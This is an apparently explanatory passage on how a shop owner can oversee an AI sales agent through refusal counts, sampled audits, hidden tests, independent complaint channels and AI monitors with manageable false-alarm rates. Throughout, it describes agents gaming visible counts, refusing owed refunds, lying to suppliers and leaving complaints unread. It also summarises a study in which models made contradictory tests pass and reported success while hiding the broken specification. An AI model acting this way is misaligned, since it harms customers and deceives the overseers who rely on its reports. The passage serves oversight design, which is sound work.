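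Now suppose the agent starts refusing 30% of requests, or 12 a month. If the average refund is £12.50, the eight extra refusals add only £100 to monthly profit. An owner who decides when to audit by counting refusals would audit about 98% of these months, compared with 9% for an owner who waits for low profit.

To find how many refund requests went unpaid, the owner should count the requests in the mailbox and subtract the refunds on the bank statement. The agent's log may be missing some requests, because an agent may leave complaints unread, as in the Harvard experiment.

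Lies to suppliers are harder to count, but the owner can check a sample. If the agent states a false price in a tenth of its bargaining messages, an owner who compares ten messages with the invoices has a 65% chance of finding at least one lie. This takes perhaps 15 minutes.

To look for overcharging, the owner can compare prices with costs. If the margin rises because supplies got cheaper, the owner has reason to read the agent's messages to suppliers. If it rises because prices went up without higher costs, the agent's pricing notes and any messages to competitors are worth reading. The owner should compare the margin with a fixed starting level instead of last month's, because a margin that grows by 1% a month never changes sharply but is nearly 13% higher after a year. A higher margin does not prove misconduct, since an honest shop may also raise its prices.

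Holdout tests can measure harm as well as profit, but the owner has to choose the outcome carefully. A test that compares profit with and without the refusals would show that refusing refunds makes money, but it wouldn't reveal the harm. The owner could instead have a person handle a randomly chosen fifth of refund requests and compare refusal rates. After six months, the person would have decided about 48 requests and the agent about 192. If the person refuses 10% and the agent 30%, the gap is three to four times what chance alone would typically produce. The person would have to decide about eight requests a month.

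The Commonplace, a newsletter, describes a large randomized deployment at Alibaba in which help from AI agents reduced handling time but lowered customers' ratings unless humans stepped in. A manager who measured only handling time would have seen an improvement. The experiment also recorded ratings, so managers could see the harm without waiting for profit to fall.

### Agents that satisfy the measure

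An agent can game any of these counts. If it knows about the limit of seven refusals, it could refuse the six largest claims and pay the 34 smallest. It could also offer store credit to everyone owed money, which might be recorded as a refund if the counting is careless.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested this kind of behaviour in programming. The models had a written specification and a set of tests to pass, at least one of which contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 never edited a test. It rewrote its own program until the contradictory test passed, then reported that all tests had passed, which was true but concealed that the program no longer met the specification. When models cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of episodes. In an extension with other models, the rate ranged from 84% for Kimi K3 to zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

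One remedy in that study is independent verification with hidden tests, which the researchers say should be measured rather than assumed. The invented customer with the kettle is one such test. The owner could also change which harms to count each month and keep the choice out of any file the agent can read. If the owner checks only the visible count, they will learn mainly whether the agent can keep that count below seven.

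### Complaints that bypass the agent

People outside the business can report harm that the owner never thought to measure. Olken tested this too. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting, but neither measure reduced total missing spending by a statistically significant amount.

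The averages hide two results that matter for a shop. Invitations reduced the money missing from wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but did not reduce the money missing from materials. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, while the harm from a slightly thinner road was shared by everyone, so no one in particular had much reason to object. Similarly, customers will probably write about their own refused refunds but not about a price that is 3% too high, so a complaint channel is a good way to detect the first problem and a poor way to detect the second.

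The comment forms also seemed to work only when schools handed them out. Missing spending then fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, although not all the estimates were statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads connected to the village government handed them out, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable. This suggests that owners should give customers and suppliers an address that the agent cannot read, answer or filter, and print it on the receipt instead of relying on the agent to mention it.

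The owner can learn of a problem even if few customers complain. If eight customers a month don't get refunds they are owed, and each has a 5% chance of writing to that address, the owner has about a one-in-three chance of hearing from at least one of them in the first month and a 99% chance within a year.

Audits may discourage outsiders from speaking up. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending only where no audit was due. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when someone more powerful is already doing it. This should matter less for a shop, because its customers rarely know how often the owner audits the agent, and they want their money back either way.

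### More alarms than anyone can check

An owner could have a second AI system read everything instead of choosing what to review, but would still have to check the messages it flags. Suppose the agent sends 5,000 messages a month and ten of them are unlawful or dishonest. If the second system flags nine of those ten and 2% of the harmless messages, the owner receives about 109 alarms. Checking them at three minutes each would take more than five hours a month.

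An owner with one hour can read 20 of the flagged messages and will find fewer than two real cases on average. Catching every real case would barely help if the detector still flagged 2% of harmless messages, because the owner would still find fewer than two. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.2% instead, there would be about 19 flagged messages in total, and the owner could read them all and find the nine real cases.

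Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a similar conclusion about regulators in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. In their model, a firm that has been caught can redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Extra AI monitoring reduces harm only if the regulator invests past a certain threshold. Below that threshold, repeated detection and redesign create more work and may not reduce harm. When the people reviewing alarms have little time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the ability to detect violations.

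A shop's agent could produce the same cycle without intending to. If the owner forbids it to refuse lawful refunds, it might offer vouchers instead, and if the owner then forbids vouchers, it might ask for a third photograph of the faulty kettle. Each instruction stops one way of avoiding refunds, and the checking system needs a new rule for the next. Removing the agent's power to decide refunds may take less work than catching every variation.

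Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check work, not intelligence, is becoming the main limit on economic growth. That is a large claim, but the owner with one free hour faces the same problem on a small scale. More accurate systems don't necessarily solve it, because, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* points out, keeping reviewers alert costs more as errors become rarer.

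In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when an AI system gave a confident prediction, and that the best policy was to let the system decide those cases and send people only the uncertain ones. An owner could save time by dividing the alarms the same way. But a checking system can be confidently wrong about a polite, well-written lie, so the owner should also read a few randomly chosen messages that it cleared.

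Software can also reduce the work each check takes. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes ledgers, which are records of an agent's activity that are written once and can be reused in later checks. The paper stresses in its ethical statement that finding no violation in a ledger doesn't prove the agent complied. It advises organisations to keep the raw records, because every later check would miss any fact the ledger left out.

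### When waiting for a loss is enough

Some jobs don't need these other rules. Suppose an agent reorders paper and light bulbs for an office from three approved suppliers at published prices. It sends only orders and can't change the prices or the list of suppliers. If it orders too much or picks the most expensive supplier, the owner sees the extra cost on the next bill, which comes from the supplier rather than the agent. The worst likely result is excess paper that the owner can return. Random audits at £200 each would cost more than the mistakes.

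Outcome-triggered review works for the office agent because the agent has almost no way to make money by harming someone else, so nearly every fault harms the owner. The owner also gets the figure from an independent source while the records still exist, and a fault is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Finally, no single mistake can do damage that the owner couldn't afford or reverse. This last condition would fail if the agent could also buy cheap phone chargers from unknown sellers, even if the bills looked good.

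The shop's agent fails the first condition if it can refuse refunds. The owner could keep the simple rule by having a person decide refunds, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. The agent would then only order stock and answer questions about opening hours, which would save less labour but leave it few ways to earn money dishonestly.
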